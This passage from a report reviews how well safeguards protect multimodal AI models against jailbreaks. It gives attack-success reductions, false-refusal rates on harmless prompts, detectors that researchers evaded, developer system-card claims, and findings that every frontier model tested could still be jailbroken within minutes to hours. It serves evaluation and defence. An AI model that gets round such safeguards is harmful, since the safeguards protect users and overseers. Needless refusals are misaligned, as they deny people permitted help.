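The reductions are relative, so a 90 per cent reduction in an attack that succeeds 80 per cent of the time leaves a success rate of 8 per cent. False refusals were measured on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Neither model refused any of them without the added defences. A false-refusal rate of 8 per cent means 20 refused prompts, and the rate in everyday use would probably be much lower. The most protective combination of defences also delayed each answer by about two seconds.

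The attackers in these tests could see only text replies and did not adapt to the defences. Luo and Han chose attacks by their success on unprotected models, which they acknowledge may leave out attacks aimed at a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, even several at once, though they still consider detectors useful against less skilled attackers.

### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

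Developers also publish broader measures of safety. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming, and refuses needlessly less often. Human red-teaming does not measure how the model would respond to an image optimised against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in an update to its section on alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards should block the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as those of Fable 5. This defines what the safeguards cover, but only attacking them could show how well they work.

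Outside researchers have tested image inputs more directly. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) uses established jailbreak attacks to evaluate seven models in text-only, vision-language and image-generation use. These attacks make models easier to compare, but like any fixed test, they don't adapt to each model's defences.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model tested could still be jailbroken. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.
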